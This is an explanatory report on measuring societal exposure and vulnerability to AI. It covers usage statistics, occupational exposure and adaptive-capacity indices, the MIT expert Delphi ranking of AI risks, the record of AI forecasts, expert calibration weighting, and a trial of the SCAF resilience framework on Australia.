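Regular measurement suits gradual harms better than an incident database does. Statistical offices already track unemployment by age and occupation, and economists can compare jobs that AI can do with similar jobs that it cannot. Hospitals could have a sample of radiologists read scans without AI once a year and record how many tumours they miss. The loss record would include annual changes in these figures alongside dated events. A steady rise in missed tumours would then count as harm even if no single incident was reported.

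## Data on who is exposed to AI and who is vulnerable

Incident records describe harm that has already happened. To judge who might be harmed next, index builders also need to know whom AI can affect and how well those people would cope. A retired teacher who has never used a chatbot may still depend on a hospital that uses AI to read scans, and criminals may use AI to imitate a grandchild's voice and ask the teacher for money.

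People can be exposed to AI by using it themselves, by depending on services that use it, or by being within reach of others who use it. These kinds of exposure can change independently. For example, a government that banned chatbots would reduce its citizens' own use, but foreign scammers could still use AI to reach them. Nearly all the published data measure people's own use.

### Who uses AI

Microsoft has the widest dataset, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code) in a given period. Microsoft adjusts anonymised records from its own software for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the world figure at 17.8%, with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, 31.3% in the United States and 15.4% across the Global South. In the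 second quarter, the world figure rose to 18.8% and the US figure to 33.0%, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the next edition.

Where Microsoft has too little data on a country, it uses the regional average. Several countries in sub-Saharan Africa have identical values for this reason, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). An index that included these figures would show those countries as having equal generative AI use, although nobody has observed that they do.

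Anthropic publishes more detail, but only about its own model, Claude. Anthropic compares countries with a ratio:

Usage index = share of global Claude.ai use / share of the world's working-age population

In September 2025 Anthropic reported ratios of 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, and found that the ratio correlated strongly with national income. A country with a low ratio can still have many users. India accounted for 5.8% of Claude.ai use in November 2025, second only to the United States, according to Anthropic.

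The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index reports that 17% of Claude conversations mainly produced explanations, 15% documents and reports, and 11% guidance (Anthropic, 2026). Its figures on delegation are more useful for a risk index. When people write a blog post or article by chatting with Claude, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, where Claude works as an agent, the median session that produces one has a single human prompt. Somebody who gives one instruction has fewer chances to notice a mistake, but counting users makes both people look equally exposed. Anthropic's January 2026 data cover how much autonomy users give Claude and include breakdowns by country and region, so they could be a starting point for an indicator of delegation.

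OpenAI and academic economists studied ChatGPT messages up to mid-2025 and found that more than 70% were unrelated to work. Each company decides what to publish and can change its categories at any time, but outsiders can partly check the figures. For example, the OECD analysis *How people are using GenAI chatbots* compares countries and demographic groups using web traffic data from the analytics firm Similarweb.

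Surveys don't rely on the companies' records, and their results sometimes differ. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for work in May 2026. About 72% of working-age Americans have jobs, so these workers make up roughly 33% of the working-age population. Microsoft's figure for all users is the same, even though it should also include students, the unemployed and people who use AI only at home. Either Microsoft's estimate is too low or people overstate their use in surveys. AI accounted for only 6.3% of working hours in the same survey, so most of these users still do most of their work without it.

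Statistical offices also survey businesses. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten workers used AI in 2025. Denmark had the highest share, about 42%, and Poland one of the lowest, about 8%. Yet Microsoft's figures for personal use in the second half of 2025 were almost identical, at 28.7% in Denmark and 28.5% in Poland. Personal use of AI in a country is evidently a poor guide to how many of its businesses use it.

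| Source | Measure | Coverage | Recent figure | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | People aged 15–64 who used generative AI | Most countries, with some regional averages | 18.8% worldwide, second quarter of 2026 | Microsoft |
| Anthropic, by country | Claude.ai use relative to working-age population | More than 150 countries | 4.6 in Singapore, September 2025 | Anthropic |
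| Anthropic, by output | What each conversation produced | Claude users | 17% explanations, June 2026 | Anthropic |
| US household survey | Employed adults who use generative AI for work | United States | 45.2%, May 2026 | Independent economists |
| Eurostat | Firms that use AI | European Union | 20%, 2025 | Statistical offices |

### Dependence and reach

Even a business survey does not measure how much an organization depends on AI. A hospital that uses AI to draft its newsletter and one that can no longer read scans without it would both answer that they use AI. Microsoft's measure is even less informative about dependence because it excludes AI features inside other software (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools*, 2026). A power company, for example, is more likely to run AI inside its own control systems than to use a public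 chatbot site.

No comprehensive public record shows which power grids, hospitals and water companies rely on AI. The EU's AI Act provides for a register of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, but national authorities will hold it, separately from the Act's public database. In finance, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to keep a register of their technology suppliers since January 2025. For services that support important functions, the firms must also assess how easily they could replace the supplier. Supervisors use the registers to find suppliers on which many firms depend. If governments asked hospitals and power companies the same questions, along with one about AI, they would have most of the data on dependence that an index needs.

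Internet access is a rough proxy for reach, which depends on how easily a message or an attack can get to people. Microsoft reports that 90.1% of people in the Global North are online and 27.5% use AI, compared with 65.7% and 15.4% in the Global South. The North's rate is 1.8 times the South's for AI use but only 1.4 times for internet access, so an index based on AI use would make poor countries look much less exposed to AI-written fraud than they are.

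Language also affects AI's reach. Microsoft attributes part of the growth in Japan's AI use to models that handle Japanese better. On one test of general knowledge, accuracy in Japanese rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 80% with GPT-4o. On a harder test, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English. This progress probably also makes foreign scammers harder to spot, since clumsy Japanese used to give them away. An indicator of reach could therefore combine the share of people online with how well freely available models write the local language.

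### How researchers score the exposure of jobs

Researchers have done more to measure exposure to AI in employment than in any other area. An exposure score estimates how much of a job AI could help with. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) finds that most policy work relies on one set of scores, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023.

Eloundou's team started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Human raters and a language model judged whether access to a language model would cut the time for each task by at least half without lowering quality. A common version of the score gives a full point if the model alone would be enough, and half a point if it would also need extra software. In simplified form:

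Exposure = (tasks for a model alone + ½ × tasks that also need extra software) / all tasks

Suppose a payroll clerk has 20 tasks. A model could speed up eight on its own and six more with extra software. Tasks that need extra software count half, so the clerk's exposure is (8 + 3) / 20, or 55%. "GPTs are GPTs" (Eloundou et al.) estimated that 80% of American workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and that 19% had at least half.

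The result depends heavily on the rater. Lund and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Yin and colleagues repeated the exercise with three newer models as raters, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that combine mental and physical work.

Demirer and colleagues argue, in another paper that Lund's team reviews, that the order of tasks matters too. Two jobs might each have five steps, three of which AI can do. In the first job, those three steps come in a row, so an employer can hand them all to AI together. In the second, they are the first, third and fifth steps, so a worker has to do the ones in between. The first job is easier to automate, even though both score 60%.

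The scores also describe American jobs. Researchers in Denmark and the United Kingdom had to match the scores to their countries' job categories, and the Danish analysis covered only occupations with a clear equivalent. O\*NET has no separate category for data workers, many of them in the Global South, whose labour AI companies use to build their models.

### Which workers could adapt

Exposure scores do not measure how much losing a job would harm a worker. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of adaptive capacity for 356 occupations that cover 95.9% of the US workforce. They chose four components that earlier research had linked to how people fare after losing a job.

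| Component | Measure for each occupation | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Median wealth that workers could quickly turn into cash | People with savings can afford a longer job search |
| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or over | After losing a job, people aged 55–64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find another than those aged 35–44 |
| Location | Density of jobs where the workers live | Displaced Swedish workers lost more earnings in sparsely populated areas |
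| Transferable skills | Similarity to other occupations, with more weight on growing ones | A 10-point rise in transferability went with 1–4% smaller earnings losses |

Manning and Aguirre put the four components on a common scale and combined them into a measure of workers' ability to adapt. This measure had a correlation of 0.50 with Eloundou's exposure scores, so workers in more exposed jobs tended to be better able to adapt, whereas the people most exposed to floods are often the least able to.

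The next table divides the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter by their capacity to adapt. The last column shows roughly what the numbers would be if exposure and capacity were unrelated.

| Adaptive capacity | Highly exposed workers | If unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 26.5 million | 18.6 million |
| Below the median but not in the bottom quarter | 4.5 million | 9.3 million |
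| Bottom quarter | 6.1 million | 9.3 million |

Taking capacity into account changes which workers and places look most at risk. Software developers, lawyers and financial managers all have high exposure scores, but also savings and skills that other employers want. The 6.1 million workers with high exposure and low capacity are mainly in clerical and administrative jobs. *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) lists office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million) and receptionists (965,000) among the largest groups. About 86% of the 6.1 million are women. Highly exposed workers in San Jose and Seattle mostly have high capacity, while those with low capacity make up a larger share of jobs in college towns and state capitals such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois.

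The correlation between exposure and capacity persists across many alternative versions of the index, but the scores of individual occupations are less stable. Those scores are also averages, and two office clerks may have very different savings. A more serious weakness is that most of the evidence comes from local layoffs, after which similar jobs remained open elsewhere. If AI displaced payroll clerks, bookkeepers and secretaries at the same time, a payroll clerk's skills would transfer to jobs that were also disappearing. The index is therefore likely to be least reliable in a severe disruption, the case that matters most for societal risk.

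### What happened to exposed jobs

Exposure scores predict fairly well where people use AI. Manning and Aguirre cite a correlation of about 0.67 between an occupation's score and actual AI use. The evidence on job losses is more mixed.

Some studies do find losses. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, built an exposure score that could be updated as AI improved and compared it with US employment data. They emphasise that exposure measures what AI could do and does not show whether it replaces workers or helps them. Lund and colleagues report that, in this study, a 10-point rise in exposure went with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25. For two occupations 40 points apart in exposure, that would imply an employment gap of 22 to 34 percentage points within two years. A gap that large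 would be hard to miss in national statistics, so the study's finding that exposed jobs did worse is more reliable than its estimate of how much worse.

Software development is among the occupations most exposed to AI, but Microsoft reports that the number of US software developers rose by 8.5% in 2025 to a record 2.2 million. Microsoft sells AI coding tools and so has an interest in reporting job growth, though the employment figures for early 2026 come from official statistics. It suggests, plausibly, that companies may order more software if it becomes cheaper to write.

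A single exposure score may also be too crude. Lund and colleagues describe work by Frank and colleagues, who found that different scores were only weakly correlated and sometimes pointed in opposite directions. No single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a combination of five accounted for 29.8% of the variation in that risk between occupations. Klein Teeselink and Carey studied job advertisements in 39 countries and found that wages stagnated and jobs disappeared only where AI lowered the expertise that a job required.

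Age may affect exposure and adaptive capacity in opposite directions. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment fell more for young workers in highly exposed occupations, but not in less exposed ones, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. Manning and Aguirre's main index treats a younger workforce as a strength. Both could be right, because young people may be more likely to lose work to AI while older people find it harder to recover. In Anthropic's 2026 survey of about 9,700 Claude users, people with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates of the share of their tasks AI could do that were about 10 percentage points lower than newcomers' estimates. These users don't represent workers in general, but their answers suggest that exposure varies with seniority within the same occupation. An index should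 therefore score exposure separately for junior and senior workers within each occupation.

### Proxies for vulnerability and coping capacity

Most other AI harms have no equivalent of Manning and Aguirre's index, so index builders would have to choose proxies. Many obvious proxies mainly track national income, which is also why different disaster indices agree so closely on coping capacity. A useful proxy should affect the outcome of a specific harm and differ between equally rich countries.

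Patching speed, the time an organisation takes to install a fix for a known software flaw, probably meets both conditions. Suppose attackers need five days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and AI cuts this to one day. The table shows how long two organisations would remain open to attack.

| Time to install the fix | Attack ready after 5 days | Attack ready after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
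| 7 days | 2 days | 6 days |
| 30 days | 25 days | 29 days |

AI triples the danger period for an organisation that patches within a week but adds only 16% for one that patches within a month. Patching within a week is still much safer, but it offers less protection than it used to. An index would need to score patching speed against how fast attackers currently work, since a fixed target would soon be out of date.

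An index could partly measure patching without relying on what governments report. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, scans the internet every day and publishes counts of vulnerable machines by country. The scans miss machines behind firewalls, which include much hospital equipment.

Cybersecurity staffing is also specific to cyberattacks, but a national headcount probably rises with national income because banks and technology companies in rich countries employ many of the specialists. Those specialists would be little help to a small town whose water company was attacked. The share of essential services that could get a trained responder within a day would be more informative, though somebody would have to collect the data.

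Health reserves, such as spare beds and stocks of protective equipment, would matter as much in a natural epidemic as in an engineered one. They are only loosely related to national income. Germany, for example, has about three times as many hospital beds per person as the United Kingdom. An AI index should include health reserves as a measure of general resilience, not of preparation for AI in particular.

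The pandemic provides some evidence for using institutional trust as an indicator. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022 and found that infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and each other, but had no clear relation to preparedness scores. Trust could be less helpful against AI, because people who trust officials are more likely to follow a genuine warning but may also believe a fake message in the mayor's cloned voice. Surveys of trust are also unreliable where people are afraid to criticise the government.

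The table sorts these and other proxies. The last column is a judgement that builders should check against data.

| Proxy | Harm it bears on | Likely link with national income |
|---|---|---|
| Patching speed | Cyberattacks | Weak to moderate |
| Days a service can run without its AI supplier | AI outages | Unclear, possibly reversed |
| Cybersecurity staff per worker | Cyberattacks | Strong |
| Spare beds and medical stocks | Epidemics of any origin | Moderate |
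| Trust in government | Epidemics and manipulation | Weak |
| Schooling, digital skills and quality of government | Nearly all harms | Strong |

Indicators that track income can also cancel each other out when combined. AI use rises with income, while lack of coping capacity falls. Suppose a rich country scores 8 for use and 2 for lack of coping capacity, and a poor country scores 2 and 8. The two countries would get the same risk score whether the index used a geometric mean (4) or an arithmetic mean (5), even though the rich country might suffer most from an AI outage and the poor country from fraud that its police could not investigate.

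### The UK's attempt to fill the gaps

The Societal Resilience team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) plans to collect some of the missing data. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* sets out four steps: map where and how people use frontier AI, measure which groups and systems are vulnerable, build risk indicators and monitoring systems, and test possible remedies. The mapping is meant to include unapproved uses, such as employees using chatbots without permission, which a survey of managers would miss. AISI also funds outside researchers through its Challenge Fund.

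The AISI team has four priorities: overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system. These mostly concern dependence and reach, where data are scarcest. AISI chose harms that could be serious and that it believes it can track. This is sensible for a new team, but an index that copied the list would leave out some harms that are hard to measure, even dangerous ones.

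The plan contains no indicators, baselines or thresholds. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report includes some early measurements of emotional dependence. In a survey of about 2,000 UK adults, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. AISI researchers followed an online community of people who use AI companions. When the companion service went down, posts surged and some users described symptoms of withdrawal.

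The outage is evidence of dependence, which the survey does not measure, because it shows what happened when people lost the service rather than how they used it. Governments could study critical infrastructure in the same way by recording, each time a major AI provider has an outage, which hospitals, banks and public offices slow down or stop, and how long each takes to recover.

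## What expert surveys can supply

Until somebody collects outage records of this kind, index builders have to rely partly on judgement. Experts can help them choose indicators, set weights and estimate the chance of events that have never happened. Volcanologists used formal expert judgement in this way during the long eruption on Montserrat. But Colson and Cooke (2018) point out in *Expert Elicitation* that people turn to experts when data are missing, which is also when their answers are hardest to check.

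Many such surveys use the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War. Panel members answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organisers then show everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and members can revise their answers. There are usually two or three rounds. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and reading the reasons clears up misunderstandings. A panel can still converge on a wrong answer.

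### MIT's ranking of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. The core team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

The experts considered 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository. They gave detailed ratings only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that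 nobody would add new safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
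| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With safeguards, five were still above 10%: three from the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

These numbers are less alarming than they sound, because a risk can reach the top level through financial losses alone, at about $20 billion a year for five years. Putting a million deaths and $100 billion at the same level also implies that one death is equivalent to $100,000, while American regulators typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million. Ravallion criticized hidden exchange rates of this kind.

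The chances cannot be combined into an overall probability of catastrophe because the risk categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon, for example, would fit under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% only if the risks were independent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability and warn readers not to infer one.

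### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven types of actor and 14 industry sectors were to each risk. Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability as exposure plus sensitivity. Exposure is how much an actor's staff, activities and property use or depend on AI systems, and sensitivity is how badly the actor would suffer if the hazard occurred.

This definition differs from INFORM's, which groups exposure with hazard. An index that multiplied the MIT ratings by a separate exposure score would count exposure twice. The experts gave one rating for both parts, so nobody can separate them.

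AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as members of the public, had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. Developers generally got 3 or 4, and companies that supply computing power or data got 2 for most risks. For responsibility for dealing with the risks, developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors, such as governments and standards bodies, mostly got 4 or 5, while affected stakeholders got 2 or 3.

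The people the experts consider most vulnerable to AI are therefore not those they hold most responsible for making it safe. Saeri and colleagues compare this to aviation, where passengers die in crashes that manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing. They argue that AI lacks the binding standards and liability rules that give those responsible a reason to act. However, the gap is partly a result of how the study defines its categories. It defines affected stakeholders as people affected by AI decisions or outputs, so experts had little reason to rate them as safe.

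Experts rated the information, national security and finance sectors as the most vulnerable. Health care got a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. These sectors are too broad for most indicators. Power and water companies share a category with shops and warehouses, and hospitals share one with childcare. The study also has no ratings by country, so it could help decide what an index measures but could not supply any country's score.

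### Disagreement and missing voices

Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median and most chose the median itself. Ratings with a median of 5 met this standard 81% of the time, compared with 14% for those with a median of 3. The rule explains part of the difference, because a median of 5 requires more than half the experts to choose 5, whereas a median of 3 can occur when few choose 3.

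The experts agreed that most risks would do substantial harm but differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe. The panel's average of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, which describes uncertainty about the average. Individual opinions varied much more widely. Disagreements about responsibility may never go away, because they concern who ought to act. One expert compared general-purpose AI to a knife and thought users should answer for what they do with it, while others held developers responsible.

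Of the 211 experts whose region is known, 79% were from North America or Europe. Three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa, which has nearly a fifth of the world's people. Only nine worked for frontier AI companies and 12 for governments. Some experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

### From ratings to weights

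An index builder could derive several different sets of weights from these results. Weighting the five risks in the table by average severity would give each about 20%, while weighting them by the chance of catastrophe would give dangerous capabilities 24% and false information 14%.

The figures in the first set are nearly equal because the severity scale is compressed. Each step up the scale multiplies the financial loss by about 100, but the average counts every step as the same size. The chance of catastrophe is a better guide to expected losses because they depend mostly on the worst outcomes.

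All the experts also named the three risks that worried them most, and their answers could supply a third set of weights. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only 20th by severity. Builders who take weights from a survey should therefore say which question they used and show how the ranking changes under the other questions.

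### The record of AI forecasts

Nobody can yet check the panel's estimates for 2030, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

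| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
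| When AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most people's. Shorter-range forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The clear miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. That is worrying for an index because hacking ability is closer to a societal hazard than mathematical ability is.

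An older tournament gave similar results. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity, and 38 of the questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that AI went on to make on four benchmarks, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. By contrast, both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended existing trends.

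Expert forecasts of AI capability more than a year ahead therefore deserve little weight. An index can mostly do without them, because testers can measure what models do now and analysts can extend the trend. The MIT panel's estimates of catastrophe are harder to correct. They may be too low if the experts expected slow progress, or too high if the most worried people volunteered, and there is no reason to think these errors cancel out.

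The record is much less informative about judgements of vulnerability. Researchers can check capability forecasts against benchmark scores, but they have no published figure for whether finance is more vulnerable than health care. The nearest evidence is that most forecasters expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, which Todd thinks was right. This is a weak test, because a forecast of no change is often correct. Researchers could test the panel's sector ratings properly by comparing them with later losses in each sector, such as insurance claims after AI-assisted attacks.

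### Giving better judges more weight

Calibration weighting gives more influence to experts who do well on questions with known answers. The best-known version is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. In one study, organisers asked food-safety experts how many of 11,277 samples of American ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The correct answer was 200. Each expert gave a middle estimate and a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the answer.

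Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the two scores that set an expert's weight. The calibration score measures whether the true answers fall inside the expert's ranges as often as they should. The information score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be right by giving a huge one. In its basic form:

Weight ∝ calibration score × information score

The next table gives calibration scores for three hypothetical experts who each answer 20 questions, with their errors evenly split between too high and too low.

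| True answers inside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 12 of 20 | 0.006 |

The third expert would have almost no influence, no matter how eminent. Such overconfidence is common. Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared weighted and unweighted expert panels in 49 studies. It weighted experts by their performance on some of the questions and tested the weights on the rest. The weighted panels scored better in 42 studies, but most of the improvement in accuracy came from combining the experts' full probability distributions instead of averaging their middle estimates. Averaging the middle estimates gave a typical error 46% larger than combining the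 distributions with equal weights, and 65% larger than combining them with performance weights. Switching from equal to performance weights therefore reduced the error by only about 12%. The MIT study already combines full distributions with equal weights, so it probably has most of the benefit.

Calibration weighting could work for some parts of an AI index. If its builders needed to know how long hospitals take to restore their computers after an attack, they could first ask experts about past attacks with known recovery times. The studies that Cooke and colleagues examined had about 11 experts and 12 calibration questions on average, which is feasible for a single topic but not for 24 risks.

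Weighting experts by accuracy would help much less with catastrophes. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-run risks, so the weighting would not show whether the worried or the unworried experts were right. Calibration questions about AI would also need replacing often, because someone who judged the models of 2024 well may misjudge those of 2026.

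Another approach is to correct the whole panel's forecasts for a known bias. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who survey experts on American democracy, adjusts its expert forecasts for pessimism in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). A similar adjustment could shift forecasts of AI capability towards faster progress. Applying it to forecasts of harm would be a mistake, since the forecasts about GDP and employment did not underestimate the pace of change.

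### Who chooses the harms

Better weights would not answer the objection that experts are the wrong people to set priorities. Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* that AI's effects on society depend on where and how people use it, cannot be put on a common scale, and reflect who holds power. They think standard lists of harms hide this. As Gandhi and colleagues summarise the criticism, such lists invite trade-offs between unlike harms and let developers decide which ones matter, when affected communities should lead that decision.

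One expert on the MIT panel described a formula for estimating kidney function that overestimates it in some groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant. The expert asked whether to count all the resulting deaths or only those that the best alternative would have prevented, when that alternative might be an expensive test that the patients' insurance would not cover. The choice could greatly change the severity rating. Patients have a stake in this choice, but people qualified for the panel through professional or research experience.

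Some measurements don't depend on the setting. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) notes that developers can often test a model's outputs for bias without knowing how people will use it, but that linking this bias to systemic discrimination requires a study of society. Such tests can therefore supply part of a hazard score but not a score for societal harm. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, recommends borrowing measurement methods from the social sciences, which would require builders to define a concept such as dependence before choosing a test for it. A clear definition makes value judgements easier to challenge, but it doesn't settle who should make them.

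Gandhi and colleagues accept much of the criticism and suggest that affected communities help decide which risks their framework includes. This is the most convincing reply because it divides the work sensibly. Patients and nurses can say which failures would hurt them most and how long they could manage without a service. Security specialists can better estimate how likely an attack is to cause those failures. Communities may overlook dangers they have never experienced, such as an engineered epidemic, so experts should be able to add risks too.

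The objection that different harms have no common scale applies to any single score, whoever sets the weights, so participation would not remove it. A profile with minimum thresholds largely avoids this objection, and the people affected could set the threshold for each harm.

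## First trials on a country and a company

In 2025 Gandhi and colleagues tried their draft indicators on Australia, and in August 2026 another team adapted them to assess Microsoft. Both trials were small and neither produced a score, but they give some idea of what assessors can learn from public data. There is little other evidence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to make societies resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

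### What the framework measures

The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework (SCAF) has three categories: vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. It defines them much as disaster researchers do. In the abstract of an earlier workshop version, Gandhi and colleagues called the parts other than vulnerability "resilience capital" and "transformation potential". They now treat transformation, meaning lasting change to whole systems, as part of adaptive capacity.

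The prototype has about 45 indicators covering cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues picked these two areas of risk because AI developers already set capability thresholds for them. The table gives examples.

| Category | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Internet use; share of firms attacked | Hospital beds; infant mortality; presence of extremist groups |
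| Coping capacity | Incident response; security professionals; patch adoption | Emergency plans; training for first responders; medical stockpiles |
| Adaptive capacity | Supply of new specialists; AI literacy; AI tools for defence | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term health planning; AI tools for spotting outbreaks |

Three more vulnerability indicators apply to both areas: economic development, state capacity, and democracy and peace. All three probably rise with national income, so they would make SCAF more a measure of development, as happened with the disaster indices.

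SCAF has no separate score for hazard or exposure. It omits a hazard score because it was designed to complement tests of what models can do. However, its vulnerability score includes internet use, which is closer to exposure, and extremist groups and past attacks, which are closer to hazard. Multiplying that score by a separate hazard score would therefore count the attackers twice.

Vulnerability and coping capacity are also hard to separate. SCAF counts hospital beds under vulnerability, whereas the WorldRiskIndex counts them under coping capacity. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if a society did nothing to respond, which would have clearly separated the two. They dropped the idea because that harm would be hard to measure.

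They also considered adding loss of control over AI but left it out because its definitions were not yet good enough for assessing a society. They expected early research on human oversight, AI companies' internal use of their own models, and emergency response to make such an assessment possible later.

### The Australian trial

Gandhi and colleagues chose Australia because they knew its AI policy and expected to find public data. They used government publications, international indices and academic studies. The table shows some of the values they found.

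| Indicator | Australia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5 | OECD average 4.6 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 live births | 3.2 | OECD average 4.0 |
| Firms with at least ten workers that suffered a cyberattack | 30.5% | OECD average 19.5% |
| People online | 97.1% | None |
| Health supply chain, including stockpiles | 61.1% | 15th in the world |
| Controls on research that could be misused | 50% | 2nd in the world |
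| Developers on the software site GitHub | 1.8 million | 19th in the world |
| Government bodies that met cybersecurity requirements | 15% | None |

The trial left some of the proposed indicators blank. It has no figure for the availability of materials for chemical and biological weapons, or for patch adoption, which is one of the more promising measures of readiness for AI-assisted cyberattacks.

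Other indicators have little evidence behind them. For training in chemical and biological emergencies, Gandhi and colleagues found a 2019 article reporting that the military's health command had run no course since 2012, and a survey in which two of six Queensland hospitals had trained staff in the previous year. The GHS Index gave Australia full marks for its epidemiology workforce only because the country has at least one field epidemiologist per 200,000 people. That ratio is little help in judging whether a hospital could treat nerve agent victims.

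The researchers also had Anthropic's model Claude compare Australia's 2018 health plan for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents with a NATO standard, and Claude gave the plan a B−. They published no marking criteria or second assessment, so readers cannot tell what would have earned an A.

Based on these findings, they suggested that Australia could improve its medical stockpiles and supply chains, introduce screening of orders for dangerous materials along with better training, get more government bodies to follow basic cybersecurity practice, and strengthen its cyber workforce. The screening suggestion is the most useful because it addresses a specific gap. Australia did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The workforce suggestion has the least support, because GitHub's figure counts software developers of every kind and a government body may fail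 its security requirements for reasons other than a staff shortage.

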